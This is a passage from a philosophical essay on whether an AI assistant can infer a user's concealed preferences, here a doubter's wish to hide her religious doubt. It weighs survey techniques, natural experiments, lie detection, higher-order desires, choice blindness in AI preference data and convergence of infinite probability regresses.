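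The small gaps may also understate misreporting, because list experiments may not fully recover the truth. In Mississippi, comparing the list experiment with the direct question would have put the error at about 9 points, when it was almost 24. Blair and colleagues stress that their work is not a validation study, and that a cautious reader should rule out only average biases as large as 10 or 15 points. List experiments are also imprecise. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment would need 28,000 participants to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000.

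One of their examples, Eric Kramon's survey after Kenya's 2007 election, is especially relevant to premise 3. Direct questions and a list experiment gave similar estimates of how many people had received money from a party or politician. But the list experiment's estimate of how many had let the money influence their vote was clearly higher than the direct question's. People seem to have been candid about the payment while hiding its effect on them. Doubters might similarly be candid about their doubt but not about why they keep quiet.

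### Applying the methods to the wish to conceal

Researchers could also use a coin to ask about the wish to conceal. In Mara's region, 200 people have admitted their doubt to an interviewer. When asked whether they were content to keep quiet, 50 of them said no, but researchers could not calculate r, the share of the discontented who admit their discontent, from that figure.

Suppose each of them tosses a coin. Those who get heads say yes, and those who get tails answer truthfully whether they would stop hiding their doubt if nobody minded. If 150 say yes, the formula gives a share of 0.5, which means 100 doubters are discontented and r is 0.5. Booking Mara's weekend course is then worth −1 on average, so the assistant should not book it.

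That advice would change if even a few people had disobeyed the instructions. If 11 people who got heads had refused to say yes, full compliance would have produced 161 yeses. The discontented share would then be 61%, and booking would be worth about +0.1. Eleven people are 5.5% of the group, a smaller share than the 8% who gave the wrong answer in Mississippi's practice round.

In Mississippi, researchers could compare their estimate with an official count, but there is no official record of whether doubters would keep quiet in a town where nobody minded their doubts. This question is also hypothetical, and some doubters may not know the answer.

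Even if randomised response works for votes, using it for wishes assumes that people follow the instructions equally well in both cases. That is a reasonable bet, since scientists often test an instrument where they know the truth and then use it where they do not, but Blair and colleagues found that misreporting varies widely with the topic and the setting. Researchers could add invented items, like the ones Weaver and Prelec used, to catch careless answers. These would not catch a doubter who answers every harmless question properly and lies only about resenting her silence.

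Asking people can therefore weaken premise 4 at the first level, where an inclination sometimes leaves a record, such as a vote. No method of asking weakens it at the second level. Researchers can assume that people follow the survey procedure instead of assuming that they answer honestly. That may be more plausible, but researchers have no true answers to check it against.

### Asking people how much they hide

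Psychologists have also tried to measure concealment as a trait. The Self-Concealment Scale asks people how much they agree with statements about keeping distressing personal information from others. A high score would be some evidence that Mara hides things. But a person who hides even the fact that she has secrets would score low, as would someone with nothing to hide.

The Marlowe–Crowne scale asks, less directly, whether people have virtues that are admirable but rare, such as never having intensely disliked anyone. Someone who claims many of them probably wants approval and may be distorting other answers too, or she may be unusually good. Using the two scales together does not solve the problem, since a thorough concealer and a virtuous person with no secrets could both score low on the first and high on the second.

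A correlation with other questionnaires would not show that such a scale measures concealment, because the same reticence could affect them all. A better test would compare scores with facts that people had hidden but researchers knew independently. Even a scale that passed might not apply to Mara. Blair and colleagues think differences on scales of this general kind reflect people's beliefs about who is listening, and Mara may be candid about everything except religion. Neither scale includes a question about whether she would still want to conceal her doubt if she had nothing to fear.

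Researchers can also ask people directly whether they have withheld something. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* reports two online surveys that asked American adults whether they had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things, such as that they disagreed with a recommendation. In one survey, 81.1% of 2,011 people said they had. In the other, which was of people aged 50 and over, 61.4% of 2,499 did. The researchers expected people to underreport their concealment in the surveys too, so they regarded the figures as underestimates.

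If nobody falsely claimed to have withheld something, at least 81.1% of the first group had done so, and possibly all of it. That is a useful lower limit on how many people conceal information, but it sets no limit on how many want to, because any number of these patients, from none to all, might have spoken freely to a doctor who never judged them.

People's reasons for withholding information help a little. In the first survey, they cited not wanting to be judged or lectured in 81.8% of cases, which suggests pressure, and not thinking the information mattered in 38.6%. But they could choose several reasons, and the researchers warn that people may have thought of their reasons only afterwards.

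### The people who do not answer

None of these methods reaches people who decline to take part. A low response rate does not always make an estimate inaccurate. In Mississippi the response rate was only 5.3%, yet randomised response came close to the official count, possibly because how people voted on the amendment had little to do with whether they took part in telephone surveys. A wish for privacy is much more likely to affect whether people answer questions about privacy.

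The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because direct evidence would require knowing the views of people who refuse to give them. Blair and colleagues note that when a topic is taboo, answering at all can be sensitive, so bias may appear as missing answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite surveys in Afghanistan and Pakistan in which about 40% of people refused to answer direct questions about militant groups. Even in the survey of patients, two participants asked the researchers not to use their data. Lin's smartwatch experiment also lacked the facts that people had refused to state.

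A modest difference in willingness to answer could greatly distort a survey's estimate. Suppose that 6,000 of 10,000 people want to conceal something even if revealing it carried no penalty, and that 3% of them answer a survey, compared with 8% of the others. The researcher hears from 180 people who want concealment and 320 who do not, so she estimates that 36% want it when the true figure is 60%. She would get the same answers if 36% wanted it and everyone were equally likely to respond.

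Researchers often correct for people who don't respond by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Rosenfeld and colleagues could use age, sex, party and county from the voter file, and the correction barely changed their estimates. But no file lists how much each person values privacy, and the correction would fail if people of the same age and party differed in this.

### From the town to Mara

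Suppose a survey overcame all these difficulties and established that exactly half of the doubters in Mara's region conceal under pressure. The assistant could then assume a 50% chance that Mara is one of them. It might ask her to toss a coin, say yes if it lands heads, and answer the question about her own wish truthfully if it lands tails. If she follows the instructions, a no shows that she is content, because a discontented person would say yes either way. A yes raises the chance of pressure to only 67%, because a contented person would also say yes half the time.

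The assistant could ask Mara again with a fresh toss each time. After five yeses in a row, the chance that her true answer is yes would be 97%. But the coin protects her only while her answers reveal little about her, and repeated questions remove that protection. She could work this out as easily as the assistant could, and would then have the same reasons to misreport as when it asked her directly.

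## Can evidence other than people's answers check a model of concealment?

Mara can give a misleading answer to any question she understands. Better evidence might come from things she controls less, such as a change in her circumstances or a record she did not know she was leaving. According to premise 4, even with this evidence the assistant still relies on an assumption it cannot check.

### When the penalty disappears

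The most direct way to test whether people conceal something under pressure is to remove the penalty for disclosure and see whether they disclose more. Researchers can rarely remove the penalty themselves, but a new law or the fall of a government sometimes does.

In Chile before 1958, each party printed its own ballot papers. Voting Socialist meant requesting the Socialist paper, so landowners could find out how their workers voted and threaten to fire them. In May 1958, a law introduced a single official ballot. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2006) compares 246 municipalities before and after the law. If landowners had been controlling votes, the right-wing parties should have lost most where many voters were *inquilinos*, the permanent workers on large estates. Between 1957 and 1965, the right's share fell by 16.2 points in municipalities with fewer inquilinos than the median and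 by 30.3 points in those with more. In the province of Colchagua, it fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

A general swing to the left would have lowered the vote in both kinds of municipality, so Baland and Robinson attribute only the difference, 14.1 points, to the loss of control. This assumes that politics changed equally in both kinds of place, which could be false, since the new Christian Democratic Party turned reformist in the 1960s and appealed strongly to rural voters. The electorate also grew, and if few of the new voters were inquilinos, the figures exaggerate the effect. Baland and Robinson say they have no simple answer to this problem, and they repeat their test under several assumptions about who registered. Their interpretation is supported by the fact that the political difference between the two kinds of municipality disappeared completely after the reform. Hidden votes would explain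 this well, whereas a new party's appeal would have closed the gap completely only by chance.

A secret ballot let a worker vote Socialist while he went on telling his landlord that he was a Conservative. He could still lose his job if he spoke openly about his politics, so the results are evidence of what workers had been hiding, but not of whether they would have liked to stop hiding it.

*From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) reports an experiment that comes closer to measuring the wish to conceal. In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump won the Pittsburgh metropolitan area, but Hillary Clinton won Pittsburgh's county. The researchers told 1,600 people from the area one of these two facts, then offered each a dollar to let the researchers donate to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. They promised half the participants anonymity and gave the other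 half reason to think that a website for local participants would identify them. The table shows how many accepted.

| | Told that Clinton won | Told that Trump won |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 30% | 31% |
| Apparently public | 20% | 33% |

The anonymous groups test the assumption that the news did not change anyone's wishes. If hearing about Trump's victory had made people more hostile to immigration, anonymous donations should have risen too. The same comparison suggests that people believed the promise of anonymity, because anyone who feared exposure would have found it easier to donate after hearing that Trump had won. (With about 400 people in each group, a shift of five or six points could have gone unnoticed.)

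This is evidence about the second level, which no method of asking people provided. About a third of those willing to donate held back when they thought their neighbours would disapprove, but the shortfall disappeared when they had less reason to think so. This suggests that the concealment was mostly pressured.

However, the evidence only covers totals, so people who hid their views whatever the news could have been offset by an equal number of tolerant people who donated in public to fit in. Bursztyn and colleagues instead conclude from the similar rates of 31% and 33% that few people were fitting in. This experiment also can't show whether Trump's victory removed a stigma or Clinton's created one, but an earlier experiment, from around the time of the election, suggests that Trump's victory removed one.

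Researchers seldom have an anonymous comparison group for a real upheaval. According to Pew Research Center's *Russians Return to Religion, But Not to Church* (2014), the share of Russian adults who identified as Orthodox Christians rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008. The Soviet state had denied prestigious jobs and university places to people who professed religion, so some believers had probably been hiding their faith. Pew considers it impossible to measure how many. Pew also notes that identification with a religion rose almost as much between 1998 and 2008 as in the seven years before, which is hard to explain if people were only revealing beliefs they had always held. The share who attended religious services at least once a month rose only from 2% in 1991 to 7% in 2008.

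The sociologist Andrew Greeley asked Russians about their past beliefs in 1991. Almost half of the 2,964 people in his survey believed in God, and almost half of these believers said they had once been atheists, according to East-West Report's *Some Notes on a Survey of Religion*. The Roanoke Times reports that 22% of respondents had moved from atheism to belief and 3% the other way. Some of this apparent change of mind may not be real, because someone who had professed atheism for thirty years to protect her career might call herself a former atheist even if she had always believed.

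Hungary's baseline has a similar problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Survey Finds Upsurge in Religious Devotion* reports that the share of frequent churchgoers rose from 6% in 1986, when the state discouraged churchgoing, to 19% in 1991. The increase could mean that more people went to church or that more people admitted going.

People also have to believe that the penalty is gone. In a laboratory election in *Does Vote Buying Undermine Confidence in Ballot Secrecy?*, voters bribed by a candidate became more likely to doubt that the ballot was secret and to vote for that candidate. Some events also give people new reasons to keep quiet. *Never out of Now* presents evidence that the Arab Spring reduced criticism of the regime in some authoritarian states. It proposes that once a revolution seemed possible, discontented people feared what might replace the government.

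Suppose Mara moved to a city where nobody cared whether she worshipped, and she kept attending. The assistant might conclude that she had endorsed her concealment all along. But she may have started to value the company only after leaving her friends behind. Bursztyn and colleagues could compare people who heard one piece of news with similar people who heard the other, but the assistant can't observe how Mara would have felt if she had stayed at home.

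### Conduct that nobody was meant to see

The assistant could also look for conduct that people had no reason to censor because they did not expect anyone to see it. Devin Pope's *Religious Worship Attendance in America* uses location data from more than two million Americans' smartphones in 2019 and finds that only 5% attended services weekly, compared with about 22% who claim to in surveys. This gap helps check a concealment model at the first level because it indicates how much people exaggerate a respectable habit.

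Pope (2024), in *Response from Devin Pope, on religious attendance*, accepts that phone records miss some people who leave their phones at home, and uses a survey to judge how large the bias might be. His check on what people say therefore depends partly on what other people say. Phone data would not help with Mara in any case, because she does attend and has her phone with her.

Leaked records can come closer to revealing a hidden inclination. Hackers published the accounts of Ashley Madison, a website for people seeking affairs. The leak included seven million subscribers in the United States, according to the University of Toledo, but Michael Chohaney and Kimberly Panozzo counted only 702,309 active profiles. They excluded, among others, people who had visited once out of curiosity. Because they discarded about nine accounts in ten, they had to decide what an account means before they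 could infer even an inclination.

An active profile is good evidence that someone felt drawn to an affair but poor evidence that he wanted to have one, since he may have hated the temptation and hoped it would pass. It also shows little about whether he endorsed keeping it secret. Finding that out would require removing the penalty for disclosure and letting him choose whether to disclose. A leak instead discloses the secret for him and leaves the penalty in place. If the assistant came across Mara's private searches about losing faith, it would have stronger evidence of her doubt but would know no more about why she hides it.

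Refusing to answer a question is also behavior, and researchers have treated it as a sign of hidden opinions. *On the Measurement of Preference Falsification Using Nonresponse Rates* concludes from simulations and survey data that the share of people who skip questions about their government cannot indicate how many misrepresent their views. One possible reason is that when repression gets worse, refusing becomes suspicious too, so people who used to stay silent start praising the government. Refusals could then become rarer even as more people conceal their views.

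### Signs of lying

Mara can lie about her wish to conceal as easily as about her doubt, so a reliable lie detector would help with both. Armstrong proposes a way to build one in *Using lying to detect human values*. We often notice when people claim values they obviously do not have, because they grimace or hesitate. He first asks why a false claim would produce such signs, since by his own theorem behaviour alone cannot determine what a person values, and nobody could ever check the claim.

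Armstrong answers that people carry a model of their own values, which makes those values feel like facts, so lying about a value triggers the same responses as lying about a fact. An AI could learn to detect lies about factual matters, where researchers know the truth, and then examine a large collection of statements about values. Armstrong states that this requires the normative assumption that lying about values resembles lying about facts.

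The assumption is plausible for deliberate lies. One could test it by paying people to misstate harmless preferences, such as which of two desserts they like. But even if it held for desserts, it might not hold for questions about religion in a devout town, where someone telling the truth may hesitate because the subject frightens her.

Self-deception is a bigger problem. A reader of the post objected that people who claim values they plainly lack usually believe what they say, and overlook their own conduct without realising it. If so, they would show no signs of lying. Of the 200 admitted doubters in Mara's region, 150 said they were content to keep quiet. Suppose that 50 of the 150 would in fact stop hiding if nobody minded, and that the detector flags 80% of lies and 10% of honest statements. A researcher who knows these rates can estimate the number of liars, L, from the number of people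 flagged:

0.8L + 0.1(150 − L) = number flagged.

If all 50 are lying, the detector flags 50 people, and the formula correctly gives L = 50. Now suppose 30 of the 50 have convinced themselves that they are content. The detector flags 16 of the 20 liars, 3 of the self-deceived and 10 of the truly contented, for a total of 29 people. The formula gives L = 20, which is the right number of liars, but the researcher would estimate that there are 70 discontented doubters when there are 100.

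Even with a perfect detector, the assistant might not know whether Mara endorses her concealment or is pressured into it. Another reader observed that "I value animals" is not very informative until the speaker says what she values them more than. Similarly, if Mara says that she is happy to keep her doubt to herself, she may mean that she prefers silence to losing her friends. The detector would correctly classify her statement as honest, even if she would speak freely if she did not risk losing them.

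### What people assume about one another

Armstrong has also suggested learning from how people judge one another. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Alice is playing poker with Bob and calls his bet. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and want to lose to him. Someone who knew her could look at how she responds to his flirting or what she tells her closest friends. Armstrong argues, as he does about the chocolate bidder, that these clues help only because we already assume a great deal about people.

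He concludes that designers could extract the assumptions people already use and apply them to anyone, instead of working out the right ones from first principles. A critic in the discussion that followed objected that this is no easier than learning preferences directly, because people's methods of interpreting one another are also hidden in their heads, so the impossibility theorem applies to those methods too.

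Armstrong agreed that it is no easier, but he did not accept that either task is impossible. The theorem concerns what an observer can learn from behaviour, and he wants to look inside the mind. People imagine situations and label some outcomes as better or worse than others. He calls an imagined situation together with its label a *proto-preference*. Two computer programs can behave identically and still contain different labels, so the labels are evidence that the theorem does not cover. Using them requires the further assumption that, once suitably combined, they correspond to what the person actually prefers. Armstrong admits that reading them from a brain is currently close to science fiction.

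The critic was more optimistic about this approach than about any other, but saw another difficulty. It seems to me especially serious for Mara. When one person imagines how another will react, her brain also represents the other person's likes and dislikes, so somebody has to decide which labels are her own. Mara often imagines what her neighbours would think. If a scanner found that her brain labels staying at home as bad, that might be her own judgement or the one she expects from them.

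It also matters how well people's ordinary assumptions work when others conceal things. Bursztyn and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which about 1,800 Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and someone who had authorised the anti-immigration donation. They gave similar amounts whether the donation was anonymous or public, except that they gave significantly more if the donor had acted publicly in an area Trump had won. This is presumably because such a donor might only have been trying to fit in. People therefore make allowances for social pressure, and a machine could learn to do the same.

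But the Democrats were probably mistaken in this case to allow for donors just fitting in. The donors came from the first experiment, whose results suggest that few of them were. The Democrats had not seen those results, so they could not have known this.

Shared assumptions can also be wrong on a much larger scale. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that in 1968 most White Americans substantially overestimated how many other White Americans supported racial segregation. A machine trained on their judgements of one another would have learned the same error.

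### From one value to another

People have many values that they never get a chance to show. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that values are connected as means and ends, so an AI could predict unfamiliar values from those it already knows. de Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that he does not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health, which he surely values. Similarly, if someone gets a flu vaccine, we can infer that she values avoiding flu. Mara's attitude to secrecy in a town that does not mind doubt is also an unfamiliar value of this kind.

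He gives the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ).

Here r(o) is what the outcome is worth in itself, and each impact is the difference it makes to the expected value of something else the person cares about. If having x is worth V(x) and not having it is worth 0, the impact is

V(x) · [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)],

where the probabilities are the person's own estimates.

Let o be the outcome in which Mara keeps her doubt hidden. Suppose keeping her friends is worth 10 to her, and she thinks she has a 90% chance of keeping them if she hides her doubt and a 30% chance if she does not. The impact is then 6. Her mother's peace of mind is worth 5, with an 80% chance if she hides her doubt and a 40% chance if she does not, which adds 2. Hiding is then worth r + 8. If the town stopped minding, she would have a 90% chance of keeping her friends either way, and hiding would be worth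 r + 2. Her concealment is therefore endorsed if r is above −2.

Unlike behaviour alone, this calculation separates the part of Mara's wish that depends on the penalty from the part that does not. Much of the information it needs is not secret, since Mara has little reason to hide that she loves her mother and enjoys her friends' company.

The weak point is r, the value that hiding has in itself. It might be negative if Mara finds pretending exhausting. Her years of concealment suggest only that r + 8 is positive. Her concealment is pressured if r is between −8 and −2, and endorsed if r is higher. The assistant cannot work out r from her other values, because r is by definition the part of the value that does not come from them. It could assume that Mara dislikes pretending about as much as other people do, but then it would be relying on shared psychology again.

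Mara may also be wrong to expect only a 30% chance of keeping her friends. If so, her assistant would have to decide whether to respect the wish she has or the one she would have if she knew her neighbours better. De Font-Reaulx similarly asks, but leaves open, whether an AI should help someone to smoke if he smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health.

### Which of these assumptions could be tested?

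Some of these assumptions can be tested, because some possible observation would count against them if they were false. Others cannot be verified even in principle, because every possible observation would fit both the assumption and a rival assumption. Each kind of evidence relies on assumptions of both types.

| Evidence | Assumption open to testing | Assumption unverifiable in principle |
|---|---|---|
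| Removing a penalty | The event did not change the wishes of a group | It did not change the wish of one particular person |
| Unobserved conduct | A record of this kind reflects an inclination | Acting on the inclination would express a wish, not a lapse |
| Signs of lying | Deliberate lies about values resemble lies about facts | A person who sincerely misdescribes her wishes really wants something else |
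| Shared judgements | People interpret one another by certain rules | Those rules are right about what counts as a preference |
| Other values | Known values predict choices in new situations | A wish based on a false belief counts, or does not |

An assumption may be testable in principle but not in practice. For example, nobody can now go back to 1985 and measure in private what Russians believed.

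The first entry in the right-hand column holds even though the assistant could watch Mara move between places. If she attended services at home but skipped them on every trip abroad, she might always want to stay away, or her wishes might change with the company she is in. The assistant could decide between these explanations only by making a normative assumption.

Premise 4 is therefore too strong as a claim about groups, though it still holds for Mara as an individual. Experiments like the one in Pittsburgh can estimate how much of a group's concealment results from pressure, using assumptions that further experiments could test.

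## Does moving to higher-order wishes end the regress?

Experiments can show how much of a group's concealment comes from pressure, but an assistant that serves only Mara still has to assume something about her that it cannot check. It might try to replace that assumption by finding out what she thinks of her own wish to conceal, as in Armstrong's procedure, where higher-order preferences overrule lower ones. According to premise 5, this does not help, because Mara also guards what she shows about that attitude. The assistant would therefore need a third concealment model, then a fourth.

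Mara's inclination to stay at home is at level 1, her wish to conceal it is at level 2, and her attitude to that wish is at level 3. She may be at peace with the wish, or she may wish she were someone who spoke up. Premise 5 fails if the series leads to an answer the assistant can use. That could happen because there are only a few levels to learn about, because Mara's commitment at one level settles all the levels above it, or because the levels go on forever but matter less and less, so that the series converges.

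### How many levels do people have?

At level 4, Mara might be glad that she regrets her silence, because the regret shows that she still cares about honesty. At level 5, she would need a preference about being glad. Such a preference is easy to describe, but probably few people have ever had one. People can hold only finitely many separate wishes, so a designer could in principle give a model exactly as many levels as people have. One drawback is that a model built to compute every level just as people do would also copy their mistakes.

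The levels are also hard to count, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents seem to have had no view and to have answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the pattern of answers dramatically. If the assistant asked Mara about level 5, she would probably answer, and it could not tell from her reply whether she had a wish at that level or had just made one up. If she said nothing, she might have no wish there or might be hiding one.

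Suppose the assistant knows that Mara's series stops at level 3, and that her last wish is to be braver. She has the same reasons to keep this wish to herself as she had at level 2. The assistant now needs only three concealment models instead of endlessly many. But it has no better evidence for the third than it had for the second, and there is no higher level that could correct a mistake in the third.

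### Commitment

Much of this discussion draws on Harry Frankfurt's account of second-order desire, which tries to explain what makes a desire a person's own. His best-known example is an addict who wants a drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. When he takes the drug, he is in a sense acting against his will, because he has sided with one of his desires against the other. Mara is in a similar position if she attends services out of fear and wishes that fear did not determine whether she goes.

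The philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order desire is still only a desire. If the addict's craving can be alien to him, so can his desire to be rid of it, which he may have absorbed from a disapproving family. A desire gains no special authority by being about another desire, and adding a third desire about the second only repeats the problem. Watson looked for the authority in what a person values, meaning what she judges worth pursuing, which need not be what she most strongly wants. Mara grew up in the town that frightens her, and growing up there may have taught her to want her doubts hidden, just as it taught her to be afraid.

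Frankfurt answered that a person can identify decisively with a desire. Her commitment then carries through all the higher levels, and she has no open question about whether she wants to want it. He later compared this to checking a sum and stopping because one is confident that further checks would give the same result.

This may not meet Watson's objection, since he could ask where a decision gets the authority that a desire lacks. But suppose it does. Mara has decided without reservation to keep her doubt private, which settles level 2 and every level above it, and nobody else is entitled to overrule her. The assistant still has to find out what she decided. A man with sole authority over who inherits his house can still tell each of his nephews that he has chosen that nephew, and Mara's authority over her decision likewise does not make her reports of it accurate.

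Frankfurt's account explains what makes the wish Mara's own and was not meant to explain how anyone else could know it. It therefore justifies one concession on premise 5, that Mara's own reflection need not go on forever, but it does not reduce the assistant's difficulty. If anything, the difficulty is greater, because there is now a definite fact about what she wants and only she has direct access to it.

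Commitment also fails to distinguish endorsed concealment from pressured concealment. A courier in an occupied country may be wholeheartedly committed to saying nothing about her work, yet tell everyone on the day the occupation ends. By the definitions used here, her concealment is pressured, because she would give it up if disclosure carried no penalty. Mara could be just as committed. To tell which kind of concealment hers is, the assistant would have to know whether she is committed to keeping her doubt private whatever the town thinks, or only while the town disapproves. She may describe both commitments in the same words.

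### Is there a stable wish to report?

The argument so far assumes that Mara has definite higher-order wishes and might misreport them. Two works from 2026 suggest that people's expressed preferences are often less settled.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, studied *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice for the alternative. Psychologists first demonstrated it by asking people which of two faces they preferred and then handing them the other photograph. Wu tested for it in the kind of comparison that developers use to train AI systems. Fifty participants from an online panel each read 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each. On some trials, the next page showed the response they had chosen and asked them to justify their choice. On four trials per person, that page instead showed the rejected response, with a heading that labeled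 it as their selection. Participants failed to object in 91% of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

One participant picked a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then saw the other response, which described Lucifer as a planet. The participant praised this second response for its specific and accurate information.

It would be easy to conclude that these people had no preferences. Their written reasons suggest something more mixed, as the table shows.

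| What the participant wrote after a swap | Share of the 200 trials |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the response they had chosen | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 21% |
| Wrote something too vague to match to either | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly adopted the wrong response. More than a third matched the original choice, so something of that choice had survived even though the participant raised no objection. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have worked it out in hindsight, but some may have noticed at the time and let it pass, perhaps assuming that the researcher knew best. If so, part of the 91% measures people's reluctance to speak up, which makes it a small case of self-censored data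 in its own right. The setting also favoured the effect, because the page did not show the two responses side by side and participants had no stake in either one. (Language models did most of the sorting behind these figures, and Wu notes that a human check of some of it would strengthen confidence.)

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where the same person rated the same thing more than once. In one dataset of ratings on a 100-point scale, an annotator saw the user say "Hello" and the AI reply with a stock greeting on three occasions, and rated the exchange 10, 50 and 100. They found 44 cases in which someone's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% of these reflected no real preference, mostly because the content gave nobody a reason to have one, and that 32% reflected preferences formed on the spot. For example, one person gave a neutral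 answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and later a 54, and may have seen it as balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The 57% is a share of ratings that were already inconsistent, so it does not mean that most ratings are meaningless. In another dataset, 71% of people's harm ratings for differently worded but equivalent requests were within 15 points of each other. But one person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many preferences are real. They look for signs that a preference is consistent, predicts what people do, and fits with their related attitudes.

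Mara's long-standing doubt and her hiding of it would also pass these tests, so she is very different from someone comparing two paragraphs about Venus. So neither work gives much reason to think that levels 1 and 2 are empty. Level 3 is more doubtful, and the levels above it more doubtful still. Few people have been asked whether they would want to go on wanting secrecy if nobody minded the secret, and people tend to answer unfamiliar questions about their values by constructing a view as they speak. Nobody seems to have tested whether answers become less stable as the level rises, but these results make it likely.

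If so, moving to higher-order wishes makes the assistant's task harder. At level 2, the person knows what she wants but may hide it. At level 4, she may be hiding a wish or have no definite one, and the assistant cannot tell which from her reply.

The assistant could also create the wish it is trying to infer. Wu cites earlier experiments in which researchers secretly reversed people's answers to political questions, and their voting intentions then shifted towards the reversed answers. Other researchers have extended choice blindness to religious attitudes. Suppose the assistant misreads an old message and tells Mara she once said she was at peace with her silence. She might accept this, explain why it is true, and come to believe it. The assistant would then have strong evidence for a level 3 wish that did not exist before it spoke.

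### Fixed points and corrections

Even if the series has no last level, it could still have a definite result. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never ends, but it gets as close to 1 as anyone likes. Alignment researchers have suggested two ways preferences about preferences might behave like this.

One approach treats each level as the source of the level below. The same mind produces all of them, so designers can look for a *fixed point*, a set of preferences that the person would still approve of when judging by those same preferences. In the other approach, designers treat the higher levels as corrections to the lowest one and hope that each correction is much smaller than the last. The levels then don't have to resemble one another, and different parts of the system can represent them.

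A fixed point guarantees that the levels agree with one another, but the assistant also needs them to describe Mara correctly. Suppose one model describes her as content with her silence and glad to be content, while another describes her as resenting her silence and glad that she resents it. Both are fixed points, and both predict that she will say she is happy to keep her doubt to herself, so the assistant can't use that statement to tell which model is right.

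To treat the higher levels as corrections, an AI might estimate what Mara wants and what she would want if she knew more and were more the person she wished to be, then take the difference as the correction. But a trained model would base the second estimate on a general idea, learned from text, of how people change when they reflect, rather than simulate Mara's own reflection. Someone who asks herself what a better person would do usually also relies on a picture of better people that she already has. For Mara, the correction would depend on what the model had learned about doubters in devout towns. If it had learned mostly from the memoirs of people who left their churches and were glad, it would conclude that she secretly longs to speak. People who stayed, kept quiet and were content have written fewer memoirs, which is a form of self-censorship in the training data.

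A theorem from the study of normative uncertainty, which concerns people who are unsure what they ought to do, gives exact conditions under which an endless series settles. Someone may be unsure how an act will turn out, unsure which rule to use for choosing in the face of that doubt, unsure which rule to use for choosing among rules, and so on. Suppose that she measures the worth of acts on a single numerical scale and that these conditions hold:

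- she takes only a finite number of rules seriously, each rule gives every act a value, and a small change in what goes into a rule makes only a small change in what comes out;
- the same rule is correct at every level, so her probabilities for the rules do not change as she goes up;
- whenever the possible values of an act differ, its overall worth lies strictly between the lowest and the highest of them.

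Every act then has a definite worth, even though she is never certain of any rule at any level.

Suppose an act is equally likely to be worth 0 or 1, and a person gives even odds to two rules for valuing it. The first rule uses the average, which is 0.5. The second takes the midpoint between the average and the worst case, which is 0.25. She then applies the same two rules to her uncertainty between those values and gets 0.375 and 0.3125. At each further level, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its previous size, and both values approach one third.

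The last condition matters most. A rule that judges every act by its worst possible result violates it, because the rule always assigns the lowest available value. Say an act has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0. If she gives this pessimistic rule a probability of just 1% at every level, the value that the averaging rule assigns to the act is 0.99 at the first step, about 0.98 at the next, and eventually approaches 0. If she also takes seriously a rule that looks only at the best possible result, the range of values never shrinks. An assistant with a slight tendency to assume the worst about Mara's secrecy could therefore end up judging it entirely by that tendency, if it applied the tendency at every level.

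The theorem is useful to an assistant that does not know how cautious to be, since it shows that doubts about method need not prevent a decision. But the calculation starts from probabilities for how the act will turn out. Whether booking the weekend course would help Mara depends on how likely she is to attend out of fear, and reflecting on decision rules does not change that probability. If the assistant estimated it with a bad concealment model, the series will still converge, but the assistant will choose the wrong act.

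Another design tries to learn the model of concealment itself. The system learns from a person's feedback, learns from further feedback how to interpret the earlier feedback, and so on without end. It could never finish learning every level separately, so it has to apply what it learns at one level to the others. If Mara's first answer to a personal question is usually evasive, the system might expect her first answer to a question about her evasions to be evasive too.

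This is hard for people, who often miss things in a discussion of method that would be obvious to them in a concrete case. It is harder for Mara, who would have to correct the assistant's misreadings of her even though they protect her secret. The sharing between levels also depends on the assumption that she conceals in much the same way at each level. With that assumption, one can work out where the series leads.

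### A chain of probabilities

Say that a wish is *as displayed* if what Mara shows about it is true, and let P(n) be the probability that her wish at level n is as displayed. She has told the assistant that she is happy to keep her doubt to herself, so P(2) is the probability that she really is. Level 2 is more likely to be as displayed if level 3 is. Let a be the probability that a level is as displayed when the next one up is, and b the probability when the next one up is not. Then

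P(n) = a · P(n+1) + b · (1 − P(n+1)) = b + (a − b) · P(n+1).

To find P(2) the assistant needs P(3), for which it needs P(4), and so on. *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) recounts a dispute about such regresses between Clarence Irving Lewis and Hans Reichenbach that ran from 1930 to 1952. Lewis held that a probability must eventually rest on something certain. He argued that if each claim is only probable given the next, the probabilities must be multiplied together, and an endless product of such fractions tends to zero. With a = 0.9, ten levels would leave a probability of 0.35 and fifty levels would leave less than 0.01. Many people who meet the regress about concealment probably reason in a similar way. If Mara might be misleading the assistant at every level, the doubts seem to accumulate until it knows nothing.

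Reichenbach saw the mistake. Lewis had left out b, the chance that a claim is true even if the one supporting it is false. Bertrand Russell made the same error independently and admitted it when Reichenbach wrote to him. Lewis did not give in, and challenged Reichenbach to show that such a series could settle on any value except zero. Reichenbach died in 1953 without having done so, as far as Atkinson and Peijnenburg know, and they supply the proof themselves. Substituting each equation into the one before gives

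P(2) = b + b(a − b) + b(a − b)² + … + (a − b)ᵐ · P(m + 2).

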